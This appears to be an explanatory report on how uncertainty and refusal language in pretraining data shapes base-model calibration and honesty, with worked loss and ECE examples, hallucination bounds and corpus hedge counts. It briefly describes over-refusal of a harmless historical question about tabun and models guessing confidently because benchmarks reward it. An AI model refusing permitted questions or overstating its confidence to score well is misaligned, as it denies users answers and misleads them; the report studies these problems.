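# How uncertainty and refusal language in pretraining data shapes the honesty of base models

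## What honesty means for a model that only predicts text

A base model is a large language model that has finished pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Its corpus, the body of text it learns from, contains many passages in which people hedge, admit that they don't know something, or decline to help. The model learns to produce sentences like these, as it does every other kind. It uses them honestly if it produces "I'm not sure" where it really is unsure, and researchers have only begun to work out how far the corpus determines whether it does.

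### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 44%, "the" with 33%, "your" with 15% and "that" with 8%. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text so far and runs the model again.

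Training uses the same probabilities. At each position in the corpus, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the next token was "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it was "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Where a page reads "no idea, sorry", the loss is lowest if the model gave those words a high probability, even if a thousand other pages in the corpus give the answer.

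The largest of the open models described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Midtraining used the same next-token objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully. Post-training then turned this base model into an assistant, first through reinforcement learning, in which a checker scores the model's attempts and training favours the successful ones, and then through fine-tuning on demonstrations. One of the five areas for reinforcement learning was "instruction following with abstention", which means the developers deliberately trained the habit of declining to answer, and did so after the base model was finished.

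The boundary between the stages is blurry. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition. Here it counts as the last part of pretraining, so a base model may already have been through it. The midtraining data of *K2-Horizon* include instruction-following examples and records of AI agents at work in the chat format, and its pretraining data include roughly 10 trillion machine-written tokens. A recent base model has probably been trained on a lot of text written by AI assistants, even though it has not been trained specifically to act as one.

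A base model responds to a question by continuing the page. For example, the prompt might be "Who discovered the nerve agent tabun?" (the German chemist Gerhard Schrader did, in 1936). The continuations below are invented, but each fits a kind of page that a web corpus could easily contain.

| Where such a line might stand | Plausible continuation |
|---|---|
| A quiz with its answer key | Gerhard Schrader. |
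| A quiz without one | Who discovered sarin? |
| A history forum | I think it was Schrader, but don't quote me on that. |
| The same forum, another user | No idea, sorry. |
| A study guide on common mistakes | Fritz Haber. This answer is wrong because... |
| A chat transcript that someone posted online | I can't help with questions about chemical weapons. |

The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives the example of a small base model, Ministral-3-8B-Base, that responded to the prompt "List three causes of World War I." with a page from a homework-help site, including user names, ID numbers and timestamps from 2013. In an older example, reprinted in Jurafsky and Martin's *Post-training* (2025), OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.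 Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

The wording of a prompt narrows the range of likely continuations. Adding "A:" after a question makes an answer far more likely, because the corpus is full of question lists in that form, but it does not guarantee a correct answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) observe in *Position* that good textbooks print wrong answers on purpose to explain the mistake, and that a base model may reproduce that pattern. They conclude that nobody can treat a base model's output as a sincere attempt to be right, and that findings about base models need not carry over to assistants. This is a serious objection to claims about what a model knows. If a model answers a question about tabun with "no idea, sorry", it may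 be reproducing what a forum user would write, whatever it knows about tabun. The objection matters less for comparisons between two base models that get the same prompt but differ in their corpora, because those comparisons are meant to measure how plausible a continuation is under each model.

### Four behaviours that look alike

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of the model's probabilities over many questions, and it may not show in the wording of any single answer. A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, such as "I think" or "it could be". Abstention is giving no answer for lack of knowledge, for instance by saying "I don't know". Refusal is declining a request because it is harmful or not allowed.

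A model can have any one of these without the other three. Suppose someone asks a model the tabun question a hundred times, and it names Schrader sixty times and other chemists forty times, never hedging. If its favourite answer is right 60% of the time across all questions where that answer takes 60% of the draws, the model is calibrated, but a reader who sees one reply gets no warning. A second model might begin every reply with "I think" because its corpus contained many forum posts. Its hedges carry no information, since they appear equally on right and wrong answers. A third might say "I don't know" to every question about chemists and answer everything else with complete assurance, with probabilities that are far too high. A fourth, with equally bad probabilities, might refuse the tabun question when it contains the words "nerve agent" but answer flatly when the questioner writes "organophosphate"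 instead. That would be over-refusal, because the question is harmless history.

The research literature often groups expressions of uncertainty with refusals to avoid harm. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and includes both. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) makes the distinction used here, between refusals because a model cannot comply (for example, because it lacks information) and refusals because it should not.

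There is some evidence that refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing to prevent harm are related inside a model. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 matched sets of four prompts. Each set has one prompt the model can't answer, one it shouldn't answer, and a nearly identical prompt for each that deserves an ordinary answer. The first two might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist and that of a real private person. They then measured how the model's internal activity shifts between each declined prompt and its answerable counterpart. At the layer where they agreed best, the shifts for missing knowledge and for harm pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 (1 would mean the same direction). A simple classifier trained to recognise refusals for harm also recognised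 the missing-knowledge cases with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the missing-knowledge cases recognised refusals for harm with only 58 to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. All six models had been through assistant training, so the result may not hold for base models, but it is a reason to check whether text that teaches refusal also makes a model say "I don't know" more often.

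### Measuring calibration

Comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy requires a number for confidence. On a multiple-choice question, this can be the probability of the letter A, B, C or D. Free-form answers need a different measure, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" have the same meaning but different tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to a question, group those that mean the same, and use the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. Semantic calibration is how closely this confidence matches the model's accuracy.

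The usual summary number is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the answers into groups by confidence. In each group take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign. Then average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the number of all answers, and the sum runs over the groups. An example with ten answers:

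| Group | Confidence of each answer | Right | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or lower | 30%, 35%, 40%, 40%, 45%, 50% | 3 of 6 | 40% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Above 50% | 92%, 94%, 96%, 98% | 3 of 4 | 95% | 75% | 0.20 |

The result is (6/10 × 0.10) + (4/10 × 0.20) = 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. Average confidence over all ten answers is 62%, close to the 60% accuracy, but only because underconfidence in the lower group offsets most of the overconfidence in the upper group. The formula uses the absolute value of each group's gap so that these errors don't cancel.

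ECE changes with the choice of groups, and ten answers are far too few for a real estimate. Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed variant, SmoothECE. A model that puts 60% on every answer and is right 60% of the time gets a perfect ECE of 0, although its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. More important here, measures based on sampled meanings usually discard hedges. The instructions for merging answers in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) count "I'm pretty sure it's X" and "X" as the same answer, so a model that hedges constantly and one that never hedges can get identical scores.

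### Whose uncertainty?

The central difficulty is that hedges in the training data reflect what their writers did not know, whereas an honest model's hedges must reflect its own uncertainty. A model that copies a forum user's "I think it was Schrader" may be hedging about a name it has met in hundreds of articles. It can also sound too certain. A diarist gives the date of her own wedding without doubt, and a model that continues a similar diary will give a date just as firmly with no basis for it. Lin, Hilton and Evans report that GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz and much worse on arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7, so copying human hedges would have put its doubt in the wrong places. They expected that a pretrained model would need further training to state its confidence well. There is a mathematical answer to how much of the writers' uncertainty a good text predictor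 should reproduce in theory.

In this report, a model is honest to the extent that the confidence it expresses matches its own knowledge. It can express confidence with a percentage, a hedge, an "I don't know" or a flat statement, which expresses near certainty. If a model names Schrader in 60% of samples and is right about that often on such questions, "probably Schrader" is honest. A bare "Schrader" overstates what the model knows, even though the answer is correct. If a model is nearly always right on such questions, "I don't know" understates what it knows. A refusal gives a reason other than ignorance, so it is neither honest nor dishonest in this sense unless it is presented as ignorance.

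Researchers cannot observe a model's knowledge directly, so every study uses a stand-in, such as accuracy or the agreement between repeated answers. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) explicitly assumes that when a model gets an ordinary trivia question wrong, it made up the answer rather than learned a false belief. That seems reasonable for trivia, but less so for myths that the web repeats. A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not prove honesty either, because, as Lin and colleagues note, a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share.

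Other researchers use "honesty" differently. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) is close to the sense used here, requiring both self-knowledge and the faithful expression of it. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) also requires an honest model's statements to be factually accurate, which brings in truthfulness. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats honesty as the absence of lying, where a lie must be a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants the listener to accept.

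Suppose every page of a corpus wrongly credited Fritz Haber with discovering tabun. A model that learned from it and answered "Haber" without hesitation would be honest by the definition used here and would not be lying, but it would not be truthful. Now suppose the model has learned nothing about tabun and still gives a name in a firm tone. *The MASK Benchmark* would count this as a hallucination, not a lie, but it is dishonest by the definition used here because the firm tone implies knowledge that the model lacks. Hedges and admissions of ignorance matter most in this second kind of case.

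### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what a perfect predictor of a given corpus would do, but real models predict imperfectly. Counts of hedges and admissions of ignorance in real corpora show what a model could copy, but not whether it does. Tests of released base models show how they behave but seldom why, because two such models usually differ in size, data and training recipe at once, and many developers keep their corpora secret. When a base model refuses a request, for example, it might have learned to do so from chat transcripts on the web or from something else in the training data.

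Researchers can isolate the effect of one kind of text by pretraining two models that differ only in how much of that text their training data contains. These experiments are expensive, so most are small. Most also vary refusals of harmful requests, or synthetic text that teaches several things at once. Few vary only hedges or admissions of ignorance. Training data that makes a model comply with fewer harmful requests may not make it any better at saying "I think" when its answer is likely to be wrong.

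## What theory predicts about hedges, ignorance and false answers

The loss function would lead a perfect text predictor to express the uncertainty of the people who wrote its corpus, and none of its own. The same loss also pushes a well-trained base model to state some falsehoods. In two papers, Adam Kalai, Santosh Vempala and colleagues work out roughly how many.

### Why the loss favours calibrated probabilities

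Take an invented case. The same question appears on 100 forum pages that are identical up to the reply. Sixty replies read "I don't know" and forty give an answer. Let q be the probability that a model gives to "I don't know". Counting only the choice between abstaining and answering, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.98 at q = 0.9, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.67 at q = 0.6. Its slope, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.6, so the loss is lowest there. With any number of possible replies, the loss is lowest when the model gives each reply a probability equal to its share in the corpus. The same holds for whole texts, because the loss of a text is the sum of the losses of its tokens.

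No real model gets every share right, since most questions appear on only a few pages. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument that assumes much less. It concerns all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. These texts might make up 80% of what the model generates but only 70% of the training text. We can correct this mismatch by multiplying their probabilities by a factor s and rescaling all probabilities to total 1. At s = 1 the slope of the loss is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, so making s slightly smaller reduces the loss. At s ≈ 0.58 the two shares match, and the loss has fallen by about 0.03. If the model is flexible enough for such a simple correction, training should have made it by the end. The gap between the two shares, which the paper calls δ, should therefore be small.

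A small δ is a weak kind of calibration because it concerns only a single threshold. Even a model that gave every possible text the same probability would have a small δ. Both arguments also concern agreement with the corpus, which is agreement with the truth only if the corpus is accurate.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, asked how often a calibrated model has to hallucinate (state a plausible falsehood) even if its corpus contains no errors. In their setting, a model generates documents without a prompt, and each document makes at most one factual statement, such as who ate what for lunch, where and when. These facts are arbitrary, so knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others. Far more such statements are false than true.

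Suppose a tenth of the statements in the corpus occur there exactly once. By an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, about a tenth of newly written documents will then state facts that the corpus doesn't contain at all. A calibrated model must give unseen statements at least about that much probability, because they make up that much of the text it is predicting. But it has no way to tell which unseen statements are true, and nearly all of them are false. So about a tenth of its output will be false. In general, with high probability:

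hallucination rate ≥ share of once-seen facts − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections to the bound shrink as the corpus grows and as the ratio of false statements to true ones rises. Nobody can raise the bound much, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated learner whose hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus. This learner memorises the corpus and spreads the remaining probability evenly over everything else.

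The bound differs by type of fact. If half of all posts about lunches describe a lunch recorded nowhere else, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it reports. References to published articles usually appear in several places, so the bound doesn't explain why a model would invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as another cause. The bound also doesn't cover sums, because they follow rules that a model can learn.

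*Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same framework, observes that a statement counts as a "fact" here simply because it can occur in the source of the corpus. In the corpus that always credits Haber with discovering tabun, "Haber" would be a fact and "Schrader" a hallucination.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with very simple models that predict each item of a film record from the item before it. They trained each model on 10,000 records and varied how often facts repeated. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. This slower rise is consistent with the bound because miscalibration rose too. They also deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as few as 5% of the training examples, which cut hallucination by up to 40%. The same method reduced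 hallucination in six of eight configurations of fine-tuned language models. These results support the predicted trade-off between calibration and avoiding false statements, but they don't show what effect admissions of ignorance would have, because the training data were film records and biographies.

The 2023 paper barely discusses admissions of ignorance. A footnote mentions that a model is unlikely to break off with "actually never mind, I have no idea" if its training data contain no such retractions. The formal model allows documents that state no fact, which would presumably include a page reading only "no idea, sorry", but the paper doesn't develop the point.

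### From generating text to judging it

The 2025 paper covers more kinds of error and adds both prompts and "I don't know". It starts from a different task, which is to judge whether a text is valid. A classifier receives texts, half of them from the training data, which the authors again assume to be free of errors, and half drawn at random from the set of plausible errors. It has to label each one. Any language model can do this job: label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| for the number of valid texts, Kalai and colleagues prove that

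generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier wrongly accepts an erroneous text, the language model generates that text with a probability above 1/|E|, while the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the classifier's test. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misclassification rate.

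Suppose the model wrongly rejects valid texts that make up 20% of the training data, and so 10% of the test. These texts all have low probability under the model. Since the model is calibrated, it must generate low-probability texts about 20% of the time. Valid texts can account for very little of this, at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. Nearly all of the 20% must therefore be errors, again twice the 10% in the test.

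The result links false statements to the usual reasons classifiers fail. One is that the model is too simple. A model that looks only at the last two words can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time on a matched pair of these sentences. Another is that the data contain no pattern to learn, as with birthdays.

### The birthday example in numbers

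Suppose a corpus contains 100 million exchanges in which someone asks for a person's birthday and gets a date in reply. For 20 million people, the corpus contains only one such exchange. The once-seen share is 20%. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. The theorem for this case, which holds with at least 99% probability, gives:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Once-seen share | 20.0% |
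| Correction for the number of wrong answers, 2/364 | −0.5% |
| Sampling correction, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N with N = 100 million | −1.5% |
| Miscalibration δ, if the model is perfectly calibrated | 0 |
| Lowest possible error rate | 18.0% |

The same theorem guarantees that some calibrated learner errs at most 20.1% of the time, so here the once-seen share is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated learner can achieve. The sampling correction is larger in small corpora. With a million exchanges and 200,000 people mentioned once, it grows to 11.8 percentage points and the lower bound drops to 7.7%.

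The error rate weights each question by how often it appears in the corpus, where many questions concern famous people. For people whose birthdays the corpus never gives, a model that always names a date would be wrong 364 times in 365.

### How the 2025 model treats "I don't know"

In the birthday model, each question has a fixed probability that a reply in the training text gives an answer. Otherwise the reply is "I don't know", which always counts as valid, even if the language model has seen the answer. The rate of "I don't know" replies to each question is set before the training sample is drawn, so it doesn't depend on what the language model has learned.

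The calibrated learner that Kalai and colleagues construct for their proof shows what this leads to. It memorises every birthday in the corpus. For each question it then says "I don't know" at exactly the rate of the training text. If that rate is 60%, its replies are:

| Reply | Birthday in the corpus | Birthday not in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 60% | 60% |
| Right date | 40% | 0.1% |
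| Wrong date | 0% | 39.9% |

This learner is perfectly calibrated in the paper's sense, but it is equally likely to output "I don't know" whether or not it has stored the answer. It can output "I don't know" for a birthday it has stored and give a date for a person it has never encountered.

The bound falls when a corpus contains more admissions of ignorance, but if they are spread evenly across questions, the model answers less often without its answers becoming more reliable. Suppose the birthday corpus gains 100 million exchanges that all end in "I don't know", spread so that they make up half of the replies to every question. There are still 20 million people with exactly one dated reply, but the corpus now has 200 million exchanges, so the once-seen share falls from 20% to 10%. The learner gives wrong dates half as often, but it also gives dates half as often, so 20% of the dates it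 gives are still wrong.

The theorem does not rule out that such text can help, since its effect depends on which questions it is attached to. The theorem also does not cover hedges, and its model has no separate category for an answer like "I think it's 8 March". Kalai and colleagues call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" incomplete, and they list hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty.

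### Copied ignorance and copied confidence

Suppose the model that read the 100 forum pages has also read thousands of encyclopedia articles that give the answer, and has stored it. The loss on the forum pages still depends only on what forum users wrote, so the best value of q is still 0.6. The stored answer helps only to predict the other forty replies. If thirty of them are right and ten are wrong, the best predictor answers correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 10% of the time, and says "I don't know" the remaining 60% of the time. If all 100 replies were instead confident and wrong, the best predictor would never say "I don't know" and never give the right answer, even though the model has stored that answer.

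This illustrates what the loss rewards, but real models won't follow it exactly. Few questions appear 100 times in the same setting in their training data, and what models learn from encyclopedias will affect how they continue forum pages.

Leo Gao's essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* describes the same problem for any system that learns by imitating people. If the person knows more than the imitator, the imitator will be overconfident. Gao reasons that the person's behaviour depends on something the imitator can't see, so the best the imitator can do is average over the possibilities. Sampling from that average is equivalent to guessing the hidden fact and then acting as if it had been visible. The made-up wedding date in a continued diary is an example. If the person knows less, the imitator will hold back what it knows and appear as ignorant as the person. Gao considers overconfidence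 more dangerous because nothing in the output reveals it.

Gao's claim that imitation gives a model no incentive to be calibrated is compatible with what Kalai and colleagues write, because Gao is discussing the model's wording and they are discussing its probabilities. If the model gives every date in the year a probability of 1/365, its probabilities are calibrated, since each date is right about once in 365 times. Anyone who sampled the diary entry repeatedly would see the dates scatter and realise that the model hasn't learned the date. Yet each entry is still worded as if the writer were sure. Next-token training pushes the probabilities towards calibration, but it pushes the wording towards whatever confidence the writers had. Researchers have measured how well calibrated the probabilities of real base models are.

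### When corpus hedges could teach the right behaviour

Copying can produce honest behaviour if writers tend to be ignorant about the same things as the model. Suppose a model can answer half of the questions in its corpus and has some internal cue for whether it can recall an answer. Writers replied "I don't know" to 20% of the questions it can answer and 80% of those it can't. If the model ignores the cue, its best prediction is a 50% chance of "I don't know" for every question, with an average loss of 0.69. If it uses the cue, it can predict 20% and 80%, which lowers the loss to 0.50. Training would then favour a connection between the model's own ignorance and the words "I don't know". If writers had abstained equally often on both halves, using the cue would not reduce the loss, so training would not favour the connection.

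The birthday corpus shows how much the placement of "I don't know" replies matters. Suppose 80 million of its 100 million exchanges concern famous people, who each appear many times, and 20 million concern obscure people, who each appear once. Suppose also that 18 million of the replies are "I don't know".

| Where the 18 million fall | Wrong dates, share of all replies | Wrong dates, share of replies that give a date |
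|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all questions | 16.4% | 20% |
| Only on obscure people | 2.0% | 2.4% |

Both rows have the same number of admissions of ignorance, but their error rates differ by a factor of eight. The calculation assumes that the model can distinguish obscure names from famous ones, while the learner in Kalai and colleagues' proof already has the right abstention rate for every question. Even the better corpus doesn't make the model fully honest, because it would still answer "I don't know" nine times out of ten when asked about an obscure person whose birthday it did store.

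How often the condition holds in real text is an empirical question. It seems plausible for minor historical figures, whom few people know about and few pages mention. It fails for private facts, which the writer knows perfectly but which appear in the corpus once or never. It fails in the other direction for facts about the discovery of tabun, which most people couldn't recall but many pages record. People also have to write down their ignorance, and someone who doesn't know the answer to a forum question will often just not reply. A corpus may therefore contain far fewer admissions of ignorance than there were ignorant readers. Counts of hedges in real corpora are only partial evidence because they leave out the people who stayed silent.

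The internal cue does seem to exist in assistants. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each reply, they subtracted the model's score for the most likely opening of an abstention from its score for the most likely opening of an answer. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, this difference was higher for the answerable one 81% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. Yet on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the opening of an answer still scored higher. Parts of the network in earlier layers raised the difference, and parts in later layers lowered it, but often not by enough.

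All ten models had been instruction-tuned, so they could have learned the cue, or its link to abstention, after pretraining. Many of the test questions also had no answer that anyone could give, or came with a passage that lacked the needed information, which is different from asking about a fact the model had not learned. The study makes it plausible that a base model has a cue it could learn to associate with hedges in its pretraining data, but a direct test would need base models and facts whose frequency in that data is known.

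### The objection that a model can always abstain

If "I don't know" is always valid, a model can avoid every error by saying it whenever it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models and, strictly speaking, only for calibrated ones.

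They reply that such a system predicts text poorly. The corpus of 100 million dated replies contains no admissions of ignorance. If a model gives every birthday it has stored and otherwise says "I don't know", its replies would cover only about 80% of new exchanges of this kind, because the other 20% give a birthday the model hasn't seen. Its δ is therefore about 0.2, which cancels the once-seen share, and the theorem no longer rules out an error rate of zero. But its loss is high when a page gives an unknown person's birthday. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates has a loss of ln 365, or 5.9, while one that puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% over the dates has a loss of 10.5. Pretraining therefore penalizes the honest reply whenever the page gives a date.

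OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the paper, adds that a small model may identify its limits more easily. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can simply reply that it doesn't know. This is reasonable for an assistant, but a base model will reply this way only if such replies are likely to follow such questions in its corpus.

Post-training could still remove these falsehoods, and the second half of Kalai and colleagues' argument is about why it hasn't fully done so. When they asked the assistant DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They attribute much of this to how tests are graded. Under the usual rule, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with even a 1% chance of being right then has a higher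 expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way, and the tenth gives partial credit for "I don't know" at best.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence target t in a test's instructions, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain. At 95% it would expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. Vempala (2025), in a talk with the same title, presents this kind of scoring as the remedy. The arithmetic is sound, and it shows which behaviour earns the most points under each rule. It is less clear how much of the guessing in today's assistants comes from how tests are scored, because the paper infers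 the effect from the scoring rules and doesn't compare models trained under different ones.

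## How people hedge and admit ignorance in training corpora

Whether a model can learn honest hedging from a corpus depends on what people hedge about. Few researchers have tried to count where people hedge. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) searched for twelve phrases in the Pile, an open corpus of about 800 gigabytes used to train many research models. They also tested how similar phrases affect a model's answers.

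### Hedging on Stack Exchange

The counts cover the part of the Pile that comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites best known for programming. The rates are per million words:

| Phrase | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedges, total** | **222** | **436** |
| "I think" | 162 | 303 |
| "it should be" | 34 | 68 |
| "it could be", "it might be", "maybe it's" | 26 | 65 |
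| **Certainty markers, total** | **280** | **104** |
| "I know" | 245 | 69 |
| "I'm sure", "I am sure" | 25 | 20 |
| "it must be" | 8 | 14 |
| "I'm certain", "I am certain", "evidently it's" | 2 | 1 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people who ask for information express certainty, while people who supply it express uncertainty. The data support the claim about uncertainty well, since hedges are about twice as common in answers as in questions, even when "I think" is excluded. The claim about certainty depends on one phrase, "I know". Without it, certainty markers occur about 34 times per million words in questions and 35 times in answers, and "it must be" is nearly twice as common in answers. People who write "I know" also aren't always claiming to know the answer. Someone might write "I know how to sort a list, but not how to sort it by date", and a search for the phrase also finds "as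 far as I know" and "how do I know".

The size of the gap in hedging also depends on the unit. By the paper's totals, Stack Exchange questions average roughly 230 words and answers 145, so the gap is smaller when counted per post, at 51 hedges per thousand questions against 64 per thousand answers. The rate per word is probably the better guide to what a model learns, because models are trained on every token.

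None of the twelve phrases is an admission of ignorance, so the counts cover hedging but not abstention. A search for "I know" doesn't match "I don't know", and "I'm sure" doesn't match "I'm not sure".

To find out what writers meant, the researchers read samples of 100 uses. In questions, 34 uses of "I'm sure" either signalled that the writer belonged to the community or admitted ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". Another 22 narrowed down where a problem lay. In answers, 25 uses of "I think" were polite ways to give instructions or corrections, such as "I think this should work for you". A model that copies this usage will attach "I think" to advice that the original writer did not doubt.

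"100%" was an even worse guide to confidence. After removing uses in computer code, the researchers read 50 examples from questions and 50 from answers. Writers negated "100%" in 44 of the 100 examples, and 22 of those expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only 3 of the 100 expressed full certainty.

### Fifty markers before an answer

The prompting experiment used davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model. Each prompt consisted of a trivia question followed by the start of an answer, for example "What is the capital of France? I think it's". Of the fifty openings, 31 were hedges, 18 were certainty markers and one was a plain "It's". Three of the four question sets had 200 questions each and came from TriviaQA (a trivia collection), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The fourth had 53 questions about capital cities. Every correct answer was a single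 common word, and a response counted as correct if that word appeared in the next ten tokens.

Average accuracy over the four sets was 47% after hedges and 40% after certainty markers. On capital cities the gap was 17 percentage points. Most of it came from factive verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. GPT-3 named the right capital 14% of the time after "We realize it's" and 100% of the time after many other openings. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's".

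Tests of five more models on TriviaQA gave similar results, except for the smallest:

| Model | After certainty markers | After hedges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada (smallest base model) | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 25.7% | 27.2% |
| GPT-3 curie | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 39.2% | 46.8% |
| text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) | 58.9% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 82.2% |

The difference is statistically significant for the four strongest models. Percentages in the prompt worked no better than words. GPT-3 was right 57% of the time on TriviaQA after "I'm 90% sure it's". The correct answer had a lower probability after "100%" than after "90%" in 21 of 28 combinations of phrase and question set.

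Zhou and colleagues tested two simpler explanations and found little support for either. The first was that certainty markers are rarer phrases, and unusual prompts produce bad answers. But each opening's perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is under the model, had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03). The second was that hedges made the model more confident in the right answer. On three of the four sets, when GPT-3 was right, the correct answer had a slightly lower probability after hedges (53% against 55% on TriviaQA). The entropy of the alternatives to the model's first choice, which is higher when their probabilities are more equal, was also higher after hedges, at 2.98 against 2.92 on TriviaQA and 3.08 against 2.88 on capital cities. So hedges in the prompt shifted the model's probabilities in the direction they should, but only slightly.

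A smaller test comes closer to measuring honesty, because GPT-3 had to place the markers itself. The prompt contained about 50 worked examples, with a hedge wherever the model had given the correct answer a probability below 50%. On 100 new TriviaQA questions, GPT-3's hedges were then a weak sign of error. It was right 74% of the time when it hedged and 83% when it didn't. When the examples instead put certainty markers on high-probability answers, the markers were almost no guide to accuracy, since GPT-3 was right about 79% of the time with or without one. Because GPT-3 had seen these examples, the results are not evidence of how it would hedge unprompted.

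### Why this is only a correlation

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models mimic their training corpus. If the confident phrases in it come from people asking questions, putting one in the prompt would make a good answer less likely. This is plausible, but nobody has tested whether the effect changes when a model is trained on a corpus where people use these phrases differently. The phrase counts also come from the Pile, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a different corpus.

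The phrases also don't match well. "I know" accounts for nearly all of the difference in certainty markers between questions and answers, but it wasn't one of the fifty openings, the nearest of which was "We know it's". The hedges in the experiment included eight that cite a source, such as "Wikipedia says it's", which many readers would take as a reason for more confidence. Several of these were among the best openings on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, so the 47% average is not due only to doubt. Some certainty markers may also fail for a reason unrelated to certainty, because "We realize it's" more naturally leads to "difficult" or "a long wait" than to the name of a city.

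The *Jeopardy!* result for "It must be" does fit the explanation. The phrase is the only certainty marker in the counts that is clearly more common in answers, and it gave the highest accuracy of the fifty openings on those questions, at 39%, compared with 45% with no opening at all. But it was not among the ten best openings on TriviaQA or Natural Questions.

The experiments ran between February and August 2023, so the models are now old. No one seems to have repeated the experiments on newer base models. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added similar markers to finished answers to test models that grade other models' work.

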